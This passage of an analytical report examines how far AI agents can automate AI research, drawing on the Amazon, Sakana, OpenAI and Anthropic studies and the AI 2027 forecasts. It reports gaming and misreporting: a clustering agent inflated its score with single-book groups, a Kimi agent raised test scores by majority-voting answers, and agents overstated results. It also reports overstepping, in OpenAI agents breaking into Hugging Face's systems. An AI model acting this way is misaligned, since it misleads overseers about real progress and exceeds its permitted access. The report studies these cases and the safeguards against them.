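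The team made three additions to the purchase system. Notes in permanent storage carried findings from one run to the next. A second agent, the Code Fixer, corrected each script before it ran. On its first use it fixed 14 bugs, one of which would have left seven of eight processors idle for over ten hours. A third agent, the Criticizer, suggested a different direction in a few sentences, but only when the best score had improved by less than 8% over five experiments. Its most useful suggestion was to stop reworking compressed data and describe each book by the purchases around it. Recall@6 rose from 5.48% to 5.98% in the next three experiments.

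The first agent had stalled at 4.17% alone and at 5.48% with the Code Fixer. Chandran and colleagues attribute the later gains to the added agents, but they had no control run, and they acknowledge that more experiments alone might have helped. The gains might also have come from a stronger model, since the first agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the other two on the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) cites a study of more than 25,000 runs by scientific agents in which the base model explained 41.4% of the variation in outcomes and the scaffold only 1.5%.

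Still, an agent did supply the change of direction that the agents in the shadow evaluations never found. For the cluster system, people chose the changes of direction, with mixed results. Working alone, the agent raised coherence from 0.348 to 0.691, almost nine-tenths of the total gain. The team then switched to data about the books' content alone, and coherence fell to 0.633. Adding back data on customers' behaviour raised it to 0.735.

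Chandran and colleagues estimate that the loops saved about eight engineer-weeks, but their sum counts failed and repeated experiments as work saved.

### Scores, small trials and written records

The cluster agent found it could raise coherence by allowing more and smaller groups, until many of the deepest groups held a single book. Such groups are perfectly coherent but useless to somebody browsing. The agent hadn't cheated, because it couldn't alter the scoring program, but the team had to limit the number of levels and add measures of group size and genre. No run met all three of the team's targets, and Chandran and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is built into the problem. The evidence for that is limited, because the agents repeated failed settings and stayed too long in one direction. The team still found the failures useful, because they led it to solve the problem outside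 the model, in a later processing step that the agent couldn't add.

The cluster team retested each early architectural choice on more data before keeping it, to check that gains from small trials held up. Coherence barely changed (0.691 and 0.692). Someone still has to decide which small trials are worth running. In *rTaste* (2026), agents proposed five small experiments based on a recent paper and predicted which would reach a preset threshold, but they were worse at judging their own proposals than at making them.

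Written records save agents from rediscovering what already works. *Auto-RecSys* (2026) describes agents that turn past experiments into playbooks of tested commands and known dead ends, which reduced the human time needed per experiment. But the six attempts at 100 epochs suggest that a written warning isn't always enough. An automatic check that blocked such runs would be more reliable, and this particular rule is easy to program.

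### A pipeline from brief to paper

Sakana AI, the company behind the AI Scientist, has combined these choices in a general system. Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Scientist*, describe how it works:

1. A person writes a research brief. Agents turn it into a starting program, a program that scores attempts and, if needed, a separate final test.
2. Several workers search in parallel. In each round, one agent reads the earlier results and writes a hypothesis, a plan and a checklist of requirements, but can't run anything.
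3. A second agent carries out the plan. Its program replaces the worker's best one only if it runs correctly and scores higher.
4. Other agents run ablations on the winning program and compare it with baselines.
5. A writing agent drafts a paper, and an auditing agent compares its claims with the data.

The first step, breaking research into tasks, is the least reliable. The system can draft simple tasks, such as packing circles into a space, but may fail on larger ones. For the main evaluation, people prepared the five tasks by hand.

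Lange and colleagues tested several design choices on one problem, which was to improve the reinforcement learning of a small mathematics model. The best program raised accuracy on unseen questions from 47.8% to 68.0%, mostly by combining published techniques.

| What they varied | Result |
|---|---|
| One, two or four workers | Two matched one worker's best score in less than half the time, but four brought no further gain |
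| Whether workers share notes | Sharing sped up the search, but the final scores didn't differ significantly |
| Which agent does the work | Kimi K3 scored about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 at a quarter of the cost, while GPT-5.6 Sol read the instructions too literally and never retuned settings after changing the algorithm |

With three runs per arrangement, the comparison could detect only large differences. The result for four workers still fits Lambert's expectation that copies of one model have similar ideas.

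In two of the three Kimi runs, the agent raised the model's score without improving its training, by having the model answer each test question several times and submit the most common answer. The checklist didn't mention the test procedure, so neither it nor the scoring program caught the change, and people found it only by inspecting the programs afterwards. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) guards against this by hiding the final test from the agent that does the optimising, having a second agent run the test, and having a third look for cheating. These measures can protect a score from cheating, but they wouldn't have shown that the Amazon team's score rewarded groups of one.

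### Review becomes the slow step

Sakana's system also helped with a paper, accepted by the ALIFE 2026 conference, on an alternative way to train neural networks. Before submission, people added text equal to 17.5% of the draft and deleted 10.7% of it. They checked the code, removed citations that didn't support the claims, and replaced a statement that the new method "significantly exceeds" the standard one with one saying that the two performed equally well. Lange and colleagues relied on an AI reviewer's scores for the 70 research campaigns in the main evaluation, where people could hardly have given every paper that much attention.

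The best measurements of this bottleneck come from ordinary software development. In June 2025, a customer-support software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Changes per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. By the paper's more cautious estimate, AI use accounts for a 1.46-fold increase.

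The number of changes grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the number of changes per reviewer doubled. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. By these figures, about nine times as many changes went through without human review, even though the number with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds. The share of changes that received automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

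The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. He and his colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and any code that is becoming harder to maintain. A steady reversal rate would be even less reassuring in research. Customers complain when a feature breaks, but a mistaken conclusion from an experiment may misdirect months of work without breaking anything. The study does show that an organisation can double its measured output by checking less of it, but it covers only one company with unlimited AI budgets and doesn't measure research.

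AI research projects show some of the same strain. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, find that leading open-source AI projects now produce more code, with fewer human review comments per line. Part of that decline may be only because AI-written code is wordier. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of developers, found no sign that using AI for review solved the problem of having too much code to review, though teams with the most to review may be the most likely to adopt it.

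Bodkin and colleagues propose checking a sample of the work more deeply. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. This would take far less time than reading everything, but it would limit how far a company could let its agents' work get ahead of what its staff understand.

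### Does redesign answer the integration objection?

Redesign can turn some integration problems into ordinary tasks. One of Sakana's case studies started from Doc-to-LoRA, a method that converts a document into small changes to a language model's weights so that the model can answer questions without rereading it. The method converts long documents in pieces, and when it merges the results, the model mixes up facts from different pieces. The agents' score measured how well the merged model recalled the right number from a long text containing up to four numbers. Redesigning the network or adding training goals never raised the score above 51.7%. Letting the question determine which piece's changes to apply raised it to 90.8%, and two further changes raised it to 98.0%. The test was artificial, and one of the two further changes kept the program from cutting the key sentences in half. But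 the agents did fix interference between separately made parts, because the score tested the parts together.

People end up handling other difficulties. In the Amazon project, people chose the weights in the coherence score, decided that genre mattered and kept the cluster agent's notes. Frontier companies may divide the work similarly. *rTaste* cites a METR assessment of four of them, which found no evidence that any relied on agents to set research agendas or budgets.

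Improving a score can also worsen results that the score doesn't measure. In one of Sakana's tasks, the agents' changes raised the average of the accuracies for each category but lowered accuracy over all cases. In another, a model reconstructed its data better but did worse on a separate test of its features. Lange and colleagues found both trade-offs by taking more measurements after the search.

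The purchase system's vectors are an input to Amazon's cluster system, but the two systems' agents don't communicate. A change that raises Recall@6 could make the vectors worse for clustering, and neither loop would detect the connection. The team could score the two systems together, but each trial would then take at least the 9 to 19 hours that the purchase system needs, and the cluster agent would lose the quick trials that made its search possible. Jointly testing only the changes that had already passed separately would take much less time but, as in the SmolLM3 ablations, would miss any pair of changes that helps only in combination.

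## Which of its own research tasks OpenAI can hand to agents

OpenAI has published two accounts of how much of its own research its agents can do, covering far more kinds of work than Amazon's two recommendation systems. Both are titled *Research acceleration* (2026). The first, subtitled "The view inside OpenAI", appeared on 6 September, and the follow-up, "The jagged frontier", appeared on 18 November. Both describe work that came up in the company rather than tasks written for a test.

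### How OpenAI counted successes

For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent as a classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at what researchers asked of them. OpenAI sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, left out those with an uncertain outcome, and plotted only points based on at least 50 sessions from at least 50 people. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

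OpenAI's result depends on how it measures human time, judges success and handles uncertain outcomes. It estimates how long tasks take people, while METR times people doing its tasks. An AI judge may accept work that only looks finished. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably matters most, because it removes many of the tasks that are hard to check. Suppose 40 of 100 tasks have unclear outcomes and agents succeed at half of the other 60. The published success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

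Naam notes that the November report uses an updated method and a longer series, so its figures don't simply continue the September ones.

### Results by length and kind

OpenAI reports that between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight hours. The rates also differ a lot by kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site ixbt.com.

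| Kind of work | Tasks that agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

TechRadar's summary of Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports the last figure as a 75% failure rate. That overstates the failures, because an agent that needed help with a task may still have finished it.

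The low rate for inference code is surprising given Anthropic's CPU test, in which an agent made a small training program run 52 times as fast. Speed is easy to measure in both cases. Some of the difference may be because new inference code has to work with the rest of a company's systems, while the program in the test stands alone.

The 29% for building environments fits METR's finding that models did badly at designing evaluations, because an environment, like an evaluation, needs a task and a way to score it. Agents therefore seem much better at checking on a run than at preparing tasks that other agents could train on.

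### Three steps in a row

OpenAI describes much of AI research as working to integrate an improvement into one of its core models. Researchers design the improvement, write evaluations, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs during training and add the successful ideas to a core training run. Capabilities advance when all of these steps go right, and a failure at any one can hold up the whole process.

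If launching a run, monitoring it and writing inference code were independent links in such a chain, an agent would succeed at all three about 7% of the time (0.35 × 0.79 × 0.25). Independence is doubtful, though, because clear instructions and tidy code help at every step, so successes probably cluster in the same projects. A wrong setting at launch can also mislead the agent that monitors the run. Without assuming independence, the chance of completing all three could be anywhere from zero to 25%. The rates also come from separate tasks, and many training runs don't need new serving code.

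The average number of steps that an agent can't complete alone is a more reliable figure, because it doesn't depend on how the failures are related. For one typical task of each kind, the average is 0.65 + 0.21 + 0.75, or about 1.6 out of three. A person can step in to complete those steps, so the project slows down instead of failing.

The results by length also suggest that the simple chain underestimates how often agents complete long tasks. If a six-hour task were two independent three-hour tasks, an agent that succeeds at 46% of three-hour tasks would complete 21% of six-hour ones. The actual rate for tasks of four to eight hours was 35%. For March, the same calculation gives 5%, but the actual rate was 13%. Agents may be correcting their own mistakes, and researchers may be more careful about which long tasks they hand over.

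### What researchers choose to delegate

OpenAI has warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to the Argentine news site Infobae (2026). This is plausible given the data in the September report. Researchers used agents more for every kind of work between January and August, and the categories that grew notably included technical help and monitoring, the two areas where agents had their highest success rates.

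A change in the mix of delegated tasks can raise the overall success rate a lot. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and inference code, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of the tasks, overall success rises from 30% to 47% even though the agents are no better at either. Sorting tasks by length doesn't remove this effect, because both kinds of work can take three hours. A change in the mix may also hide some of the agents' progress. OpenAI says researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower the success rate.

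Some evidence doesn't depend on the classifier. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance declined in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to a main internal support channel also fell, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions didn't move to another channel run by people. These declines support Clark's view that agents can take over much of the debugging.

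Researchers value the agents. The median researcher's daily use, at list prices, rose from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over 10% ran at least 16, according to ixbt.com. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. These answers are hypothetical, and agents could be worth that much to a team even if people still made all the important choices.

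The success rates also exclude work that nobody hands to an agent, such as noticing that a good result looks suspicious or deciding to drop a project. OpenAI sorted agents' output into six phases of research that Epoch AI had defined: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Very little of the output was high-level planning. This measure probably understates how much agents contribute to planning, because it counts tokens and an important decision can take one sentence. But it also excludes the decisions that researchers make among themselves.

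Some of the work also can't be listed as tasks in advance, such as the response to the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The time that OpenAI's staff recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and it grew faster after that incident.

### The "automated research intern"

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

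The claim can be compatible with the rest of the data because the definition sets no success rate. In the six months before the report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Even in October, agents completed only 35% of such tasks alone, and a task of a few days is several times longer.

"Well-defined" also matters as a condition, because it means someone has already decided what to do and what counts as done. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

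In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it calls its new frontier model in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), it is OpenAI's first public model with a "high" risk rating for AI self-improvement. This category concerns a model's ability to speed up the development of new AI.

### Who had the ideas

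For the November report, OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models had come from. Infobae summarises the answers:

| Researchers' field | GPT-6 Astra (September) | GPT-6.2 Astra (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | People had all the core ideas, and models helped carry them out | Researchers developed some ideas in conversation with Codex |
| Post-training and safety monitoring | People had all the ideas that researchers named | People had all the ideas that researchers named |

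One pre-training researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. It is hard to say who should get the credit in the second case, though "Attention Is All You Need" lists Noam Shazeer, whose rewritten code got the Transformer working, as an author.

These answers rely on memory, and people may give themselves too much credit. The question about core ideas also doesn't cover small improvements, the kind agents found in the NanoGPT speedrun. Still, the answers are consistent with the shadow evaluations, in which agents did the engineering well but couldn't come up with a better approach.

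OpenAI's staff mostly think they are still better than agents at choosing research directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Some told the company that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that people have to review closely before scaling it up. One pre-training researcher thinks he is better than agents at recognising good ideas, but had no confidence that this would last. The change between two models released about two months apart gives some support to his doubt, though the evidence for that change comes from a few people's accounts.

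### Anthropic's index

Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Infobae explains that "led" means the model can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises, and that none of the tasks Anthropic measured ran without human involvement.

Anthropic's 26% isn't comparable to OpenAI's 46%, because OpenAI measures how often agents succeed at the tasks they get, while Anthropic estimates how much of the work its model leads. An agent that got a tenth of a team's tasks and completed them all would have a success rate of 100% but a share of 10%. A share is more useful for judging how much of its research a company could hand to agents, provided the list of work is complete. Anthropic's index can miss work that nobody has written down as a task just as easily as OpenAI's measure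 can.

Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. That is a weakness, since the model rating a piece of work may miss the same problems as the model that did the work. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, agents overstated their own results.

Anthropic also says that Claude writes more than 80% of the code its engineers merge. *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026), an opinion column in The Korea Times, describes the fear that an AI that wrote 100% of the code would be building its own successors. The difference between 80% and 26% is a reason to doubt that it would. Claude can write a program after a person has decided what the program should do, and writing code is only part of one of Epoch AI's six phases.

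The main update since then comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's research from the inside and reported in November. It studied how fast Anthropic's models improve and concluded that AI had probably caused most of a recent acceleration, but it did not update the 26% figure. The analysis of bottlenecks would have been the most relevant part here, but Anthropic redacted it, thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and thinks OpenAI has set the standard for openness, though both companies still choose what to publish about themselves.

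### Ramez Naam's reading

Naam concluded from OpenAI's September chart of success by task length that a runaway acceleration isn't close. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam thinks the data show that AI can still automate only short chunks of the research process. In his own September essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam grants that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

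Naam went further in November, after Google DeepMind published a similar chart. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

The choice of 80% makes a large difference. A rough way to see this is to draw the kind of curve METR uses through OpenAI's two success rates, placing each at the midpoint of its length range on a logarithmic scale.

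| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Task length at 50% success | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| Task length at 80% success | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% length more than doubled in seven months, while the 80% length hardly changed. Agents became able to do many longer tasks some of the time, but they did not become much more reliable on short ones. The 80% values are less certain because they come from extending the curve far below two hours, and the match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since he adjusted OpenAI's data first. Both growth rates can be right. The 50% length matters more to someone who can easily check results and retry, and the 80% length matters more to someone who has to trust an agent's work unchecked.

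Part of the gap between the benchmark and the workplace also comes from whose time is used to measure task length. METR's times come from skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might need only a tenth as long. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert, this difference could account for up to a factor of ten. Removing the full factor of ten would still leave a gap of about three times for OpenAI and four times for Google, down from 33 and 41.

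Naam's adjustment to OpenAI's data allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. This makes the comparison with METR's clearly stated tasks fairer. But ambiguous requests should count when judging whether agents could take over the research, because working out what a vague request requires is part of a researcher's job.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the gap to close quickly. According to Noahpinion, he thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI has suddenly become very good at, where a system can make many fairly easy discoveries through persistence. The comparison is strongest for research whose results a program can check, much as it can check a proof. OpenAI's September figures can't show how much of its research is like that, because they exclude tasks with unclear outcomes.

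## When coding is automated: the AI 2027 forecast and its revisions

Forecasters have tried to estimate how long agents will take to go from completing benchmark tasks to doing the whole job. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the best-known estimate in April 2025 alongside AI 2027, a scenario in which an AI company automates its coding in 2027 and AI progress then speeds up sharply.

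*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that could do any coding task in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition also requires that 5% of the company's computing power be enough to run 30 copies for every research engineer. Implementing an experiment counts as coding, but having ideas and setting priorities don't, so the forecast covers the part of research that is easiest to split into tasks.

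### Adding up the gaps

The AI 2027 forecast uses two methods. One extends METR's time-horizon trend until the horizon reaches a required length. The other, called benchmarks and gaps, starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of scored research engineering tasks. It forecasts when agents will saturate the benchmark, then adds time for each way in which real work at an AI company is harder. Lifland gives this method more weight because it makes those differences explicit.

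Saturation here means an average score of 1.5 on five of the seven tasks, roughly what the best person could reach in eight hours. The median expert scored 0.66 in that time, and the best agent in early 2025 scored about 0.6. A curve fitted to past records reached 1.5 in 2026. Lifland allowed for much more uncertainty, giving an 80% range from September 2025 to January 2031.

Each gap has a milestone. The first is writing software that would take a person about a month, with clear instructions and automatic tests. The second is doing the same in a codebase of more than 500,000 lines, and the third is doing it without the tests and with only a vague description. Each milestone includes the earlier ones, so agents have to pass them in order and the total time is the sum of the times for each gap. The table gives the median estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

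| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks (time horizon) | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

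The simulation draws each gap from a wide, skewed distribution, and a run with one long gap tends to have others. Lifland's estimate for working without tests has a median of 6 months but an 80% range of 0.8 to 45 months, which implies an average of about 21. Because of such long tails, the median of the total is usually higher than the sum of the individual medians.

The model then converts this total into calendar time, assuming that AI research speeds up as AI improves. By a rough calculation with Lifland's median values, the speed-up cuts 42.5 months to about 21. If agents saturated RE-Bench in late 2026, the superhuman coder would arrive in the second half of 2028. His full simulation gave a median arrival date of December 2028.

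### Why FutureSearch expected a later date

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, used the same method and got a median of 2032, compared with 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. Its forecasters roughly agreed with the other two about RE-Bench and gave the lowest estimate for the time-horizon gap. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch compared his team's estimates with the average of Lifland's and Jurkovic's, and he attributes the disagreement to four other gaps.

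| Gap | Extra months | FutureSearch's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Working without tests or clear instructions | 14 | Someone has to produce or check training examples, which may take as long as the tasks themselves |
| Anything else | 10 | Agents have to set priorities, divide work and communicate |
| Large, complex codebases | 8 | Very large changes differ in kind from small ones, so trends may not carry over |
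| Cost and speed | 7 | Prices will fall about tenfold a year, more slowly than the others assumed |

The first two rows make up about 60% of the extra time, and both concern decomposition. RE-Bench provides a scoring program, which agents used 25 to 37 times an hour in METR's original study, while human experts used it 3.4 times. An agent that depends on frequent feedback loses more than a person does when there is no score. Schwarz's main candidate for an unforeseen difficulty is deciding which agent does what and "how to put the final answer back together". This is the integration problem Lambert describes, but within a single coding project.

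### Can anyone measure a gap?

Almost by definition, the benchmark doesn't measure these gaps. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledge that they estimated most of the gaps much less rigorously than time horizons and costs. They also acknowledge that no existing benchmark could show whether an agent had passed the milestones.

The estimates for working without tests show how much guesswork this involves. Lifland guessed how far agents' performance on RE-Bench would fall if they couldn't try repeatedly and keep the best result. He multiplied this by two to ten, because real tasks can be far harder to judge, then kept only 10% to 50% of the product, because the earlier milestones would already have closed much of the gap. Jurkovic found in METR's data that performance on messier tasks lagged behind performance on tidier ones by 15 months for short tasks and 7 months for long ones. His median estimate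 for the gap was only 3 months, because he expected long coding projects to teach agents much of the missing skill and thought that training on checkable tasks might generalise.

The argument for listing the gaps is that any forecast has to account for them. Someone who extends a benchmark trend without listing them either assumes that they take no time to close or hides the guess in another number, where it is harder to criticise. The list also showed exactly where FutureSearch disagreed.

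A list can't include difficulties nobody has noticed yet, though, and closing one gap may reveal another. If each closed gap had a 50% chance of revealing a new one of the same size, the expected total would double. The "anything else" row adds only 3 to 15 months to allow for this. Lifland wrote that he had repeatedly seen fast progress on "easy-to-evaluate, nicely factorable benchmark tasks" and less practical effect than he expected. He wondered whether he was underestimating work that is hard even to describe as tasks. Partly for such reasons, his overall median in April 2025 was 2030, later than the model's.

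A separate objection is to the shape of the growth curve. Lifland and Jurkovic gave a 40% to 45% chance that time horizons would grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take only 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon would become infinite by the end of 2028 whether agents started at 15 minutes or 15 seconds.

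If doubling times shrink, the required task length has little effect on the forecast date, even though it is one of the largest disagreements about research tasks. For the method that only extends the trend, Jurkovic required a horizon of about 1.5 working months and Lifland one of 10 years, roughly 80 times as long. These requirements produce dates 28 months apart with steady doubling from 15 minutes (45 and 73 months), but only 8 months apart with shrinking doubling times (29 and 37 months).

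Lifland takes the curve seriously because going from one-month to two-month projects probably takes fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day projects. This is plausible, but it doesn't support any particular rate. In May 2025, after suggestions from Peter Johnson, he revised the model so that faster-than-exponential growth became more likely at longer horizons and its rate varied between runs. He also changed how the model treats diminishing returns to research, and this change had the largest effect. The trend method's median moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the benchmarks-and-gaps method's median moved from December 2028 to March 2030.

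### One number in place of seven gaps

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced both methods. It put full coding automation three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it predicted less acceleration before that point. Its new milestone, the automated coder, is a somewhat lower bar than the superhuman coder. It is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

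The new model estimated the milestone's date from the METR time horizon the milestone would require, so that one number now had to account for most of the gaps. In 2025, Lifland had estimated that a superhuman coder would need to handle six-month projects in real work. He raised this to ten years on METR's tasks because those tasks are tidier and METR's human testers start without context. His 80% range for the ten-year figure ran from one month to 1,200 years.

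Three months later, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut the task length he requires of an automated coder from three years to one, at 80% reliability, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

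If horizons double every four months, cutting the required horizon to a third brings the forecast forward by 4·log₂3 months, or about six. So roughly a third of Kokotajlo's shift came from a new judgment about how much a benchmark result means for real work. That judgment rests mostly on his impression of one model, while measurements support the faster trend.

### Projects that take people months or years

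Ryan Greenblatt also moved his forecast after recent models exceeded his expectations. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he considers software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need no new ideas. He estimated that publicly available models with good scaffolding had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on these tasks. This was about 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, and he had expected it to be four times. He thought their horizon on tasks drawn at random from the work of AI companies was two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. By these estimates, a model's horizon is 40 to 60 times longer on the easily checked tasks than on the randomly drawn ones.

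Agents manage the very long tasks by writing tests and working on the program until it passes them. A bad decision rarely ruins the project, because a failed test exposes it. Greenblatt tried this on two programs that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of work each, and got 3 to 12 months' worth of useful progress on each. The code was poor, and he had to remind the agents to continue, to tidy up and to work on what mattered most.

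He got much less from the agents on an AI research task that involved improving something already well optimised. He estimated that they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They were bad at finding ideas and at choosing which to pursue, and they spent most of their time on small adjustments. Agents in the NanoGPT speedrun also spent most of their time this way.

Greenblatt thinks that only some AI research work is like the easily checked software projects:

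- Writing a fast version of an experiment or architecture from an exact specification qualifies, because an agent can compare its output with that of a slow version known to be correct.
- Internal tools with clear requirements qualify too, as do experiments with prompts and scaffolds when a good, cheap benchmark exists.
- Building training environments and preparing data are doubtful cases, because it is hard to tell whether the result is any good.
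- Most machine learning research doesn't qualify, since it needs either expensive experiments or judgment in choosing and interpreting them.

He raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%, about half of Clark's figure for the same date. Part of the increase is a general update on how fast AI is improving. He also thinks fast but unimaginative engineers could speed up research a lot, since much current progress needs few new ideas.

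A reply to the post on the Alignment Forum, under the same title, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, suggests instead that agents succeed at the long projects mainly because the work is easy to split up and delegate, and that they would do worse on work that a huge team of people with little context couldn't share. If so, a horizon of several years on these projects is evidence that the projects can be broken down, but only weak evidence that agents can keep a year of connected work coherent.

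### How long does a task have to be?

If agents start at a horizon of 16 hours, METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, and the horizon doubles every four months, they reach tasks of H hours after 4·log₂(H/16) months. The table also gives the wait for 80% reliability and the wait if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The 80% figures use METR's finding that 80% horizons are about a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

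| Required task | 50% success | 80% success | 50% success, shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a working week) | 5 months | 15 months | 5 months |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 28 months | 37 months | 21 months |
| 6,000 hours (three working years) | 34 months | 43 months | 24 months |

The two longer tasks match Kokotajlo's new and old requirements, which he states for 80% success. All the figures assume that a trend measured on short, scored tasks continues to lengths that METR has hardly tested, and that the required task is as tidy as those in METR's suite. If the horizon on real work is a third as long, the waits in the first two columns grow by about six months. A slower trend would lengthen them more. If the horizon doubles every seven months, METR's average for 2019 to 2025, the 2,000-hour task is 49 months away instead of 28.

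Which row applies depends on how far research can be broken into smaller tasks. If it splits into week-long tasks with good checks, the wait is about five months from May 2026. That November, press reports put the best models at about a working week, close to the example's prediction. But a year-long project would contain fifty such tasks, and an agent with a 50% chance of completing each one would almost never complete all fifty at the first attempt. If the check were perfect, failures were independent and the agent had up to seven attempts at each task, it would complete the project 68% of the time. In October, OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of its four-to-eight-hour tasks alone, so reaching a working week on a benchmark wasn't enough for them to take over the company's research.

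If the difficulty lies in context that builds up over months, one of the longer rows is more appropriate. But *I underestimated AI capabilities again* suggests that time horizons may stop being a useful concept beyond several weeks of work, because people can subdivide long projects in a way they can't subdivide a one-hour task. An agent that could handle several weeks of work and also divide projects well might then handle projects of almost any length. If the difficulty lies in choosing what to work on, none of the rows gives the date, because the tasks in METR's trend have already been chosen.

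### From task length to coding speed

The AI Futures Project now has similar doubts. Its August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), says it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. In its model, the project therefore gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of a company's software engineers, and some to the leading developer's revenue. Uplift covers the whole coding job, including its messy parts, so using it avoids the question of how long a task an AI must be able to complete to count as an automated coder.

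The simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If U is today's uplift, U* the uplift at which coding counts as automated and D the doubling time, the wait is

D·log₂((U* − 1)/(U − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians are U = 2, U* = 20 and D = 5 months, which give a wait of about 21 months, until roughly May 2028. The least certain of these values is U, today's uplift. A METR study estimated it at 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought its volunteers made this too low, while Anthropic staff surveyed in April reported an average of 4. With the other values unchanged, the wait would be 33 months at an uplift of 1.2 and 13 months at an uplift of 4.

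The doubling time also relies on Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The earlier figure is a median for 30 of Claude Code's heaviest users, and the later one is a geometric mean from a different survey, so they aren't strictly comparable. Kokotajlo was struck that the estimates based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

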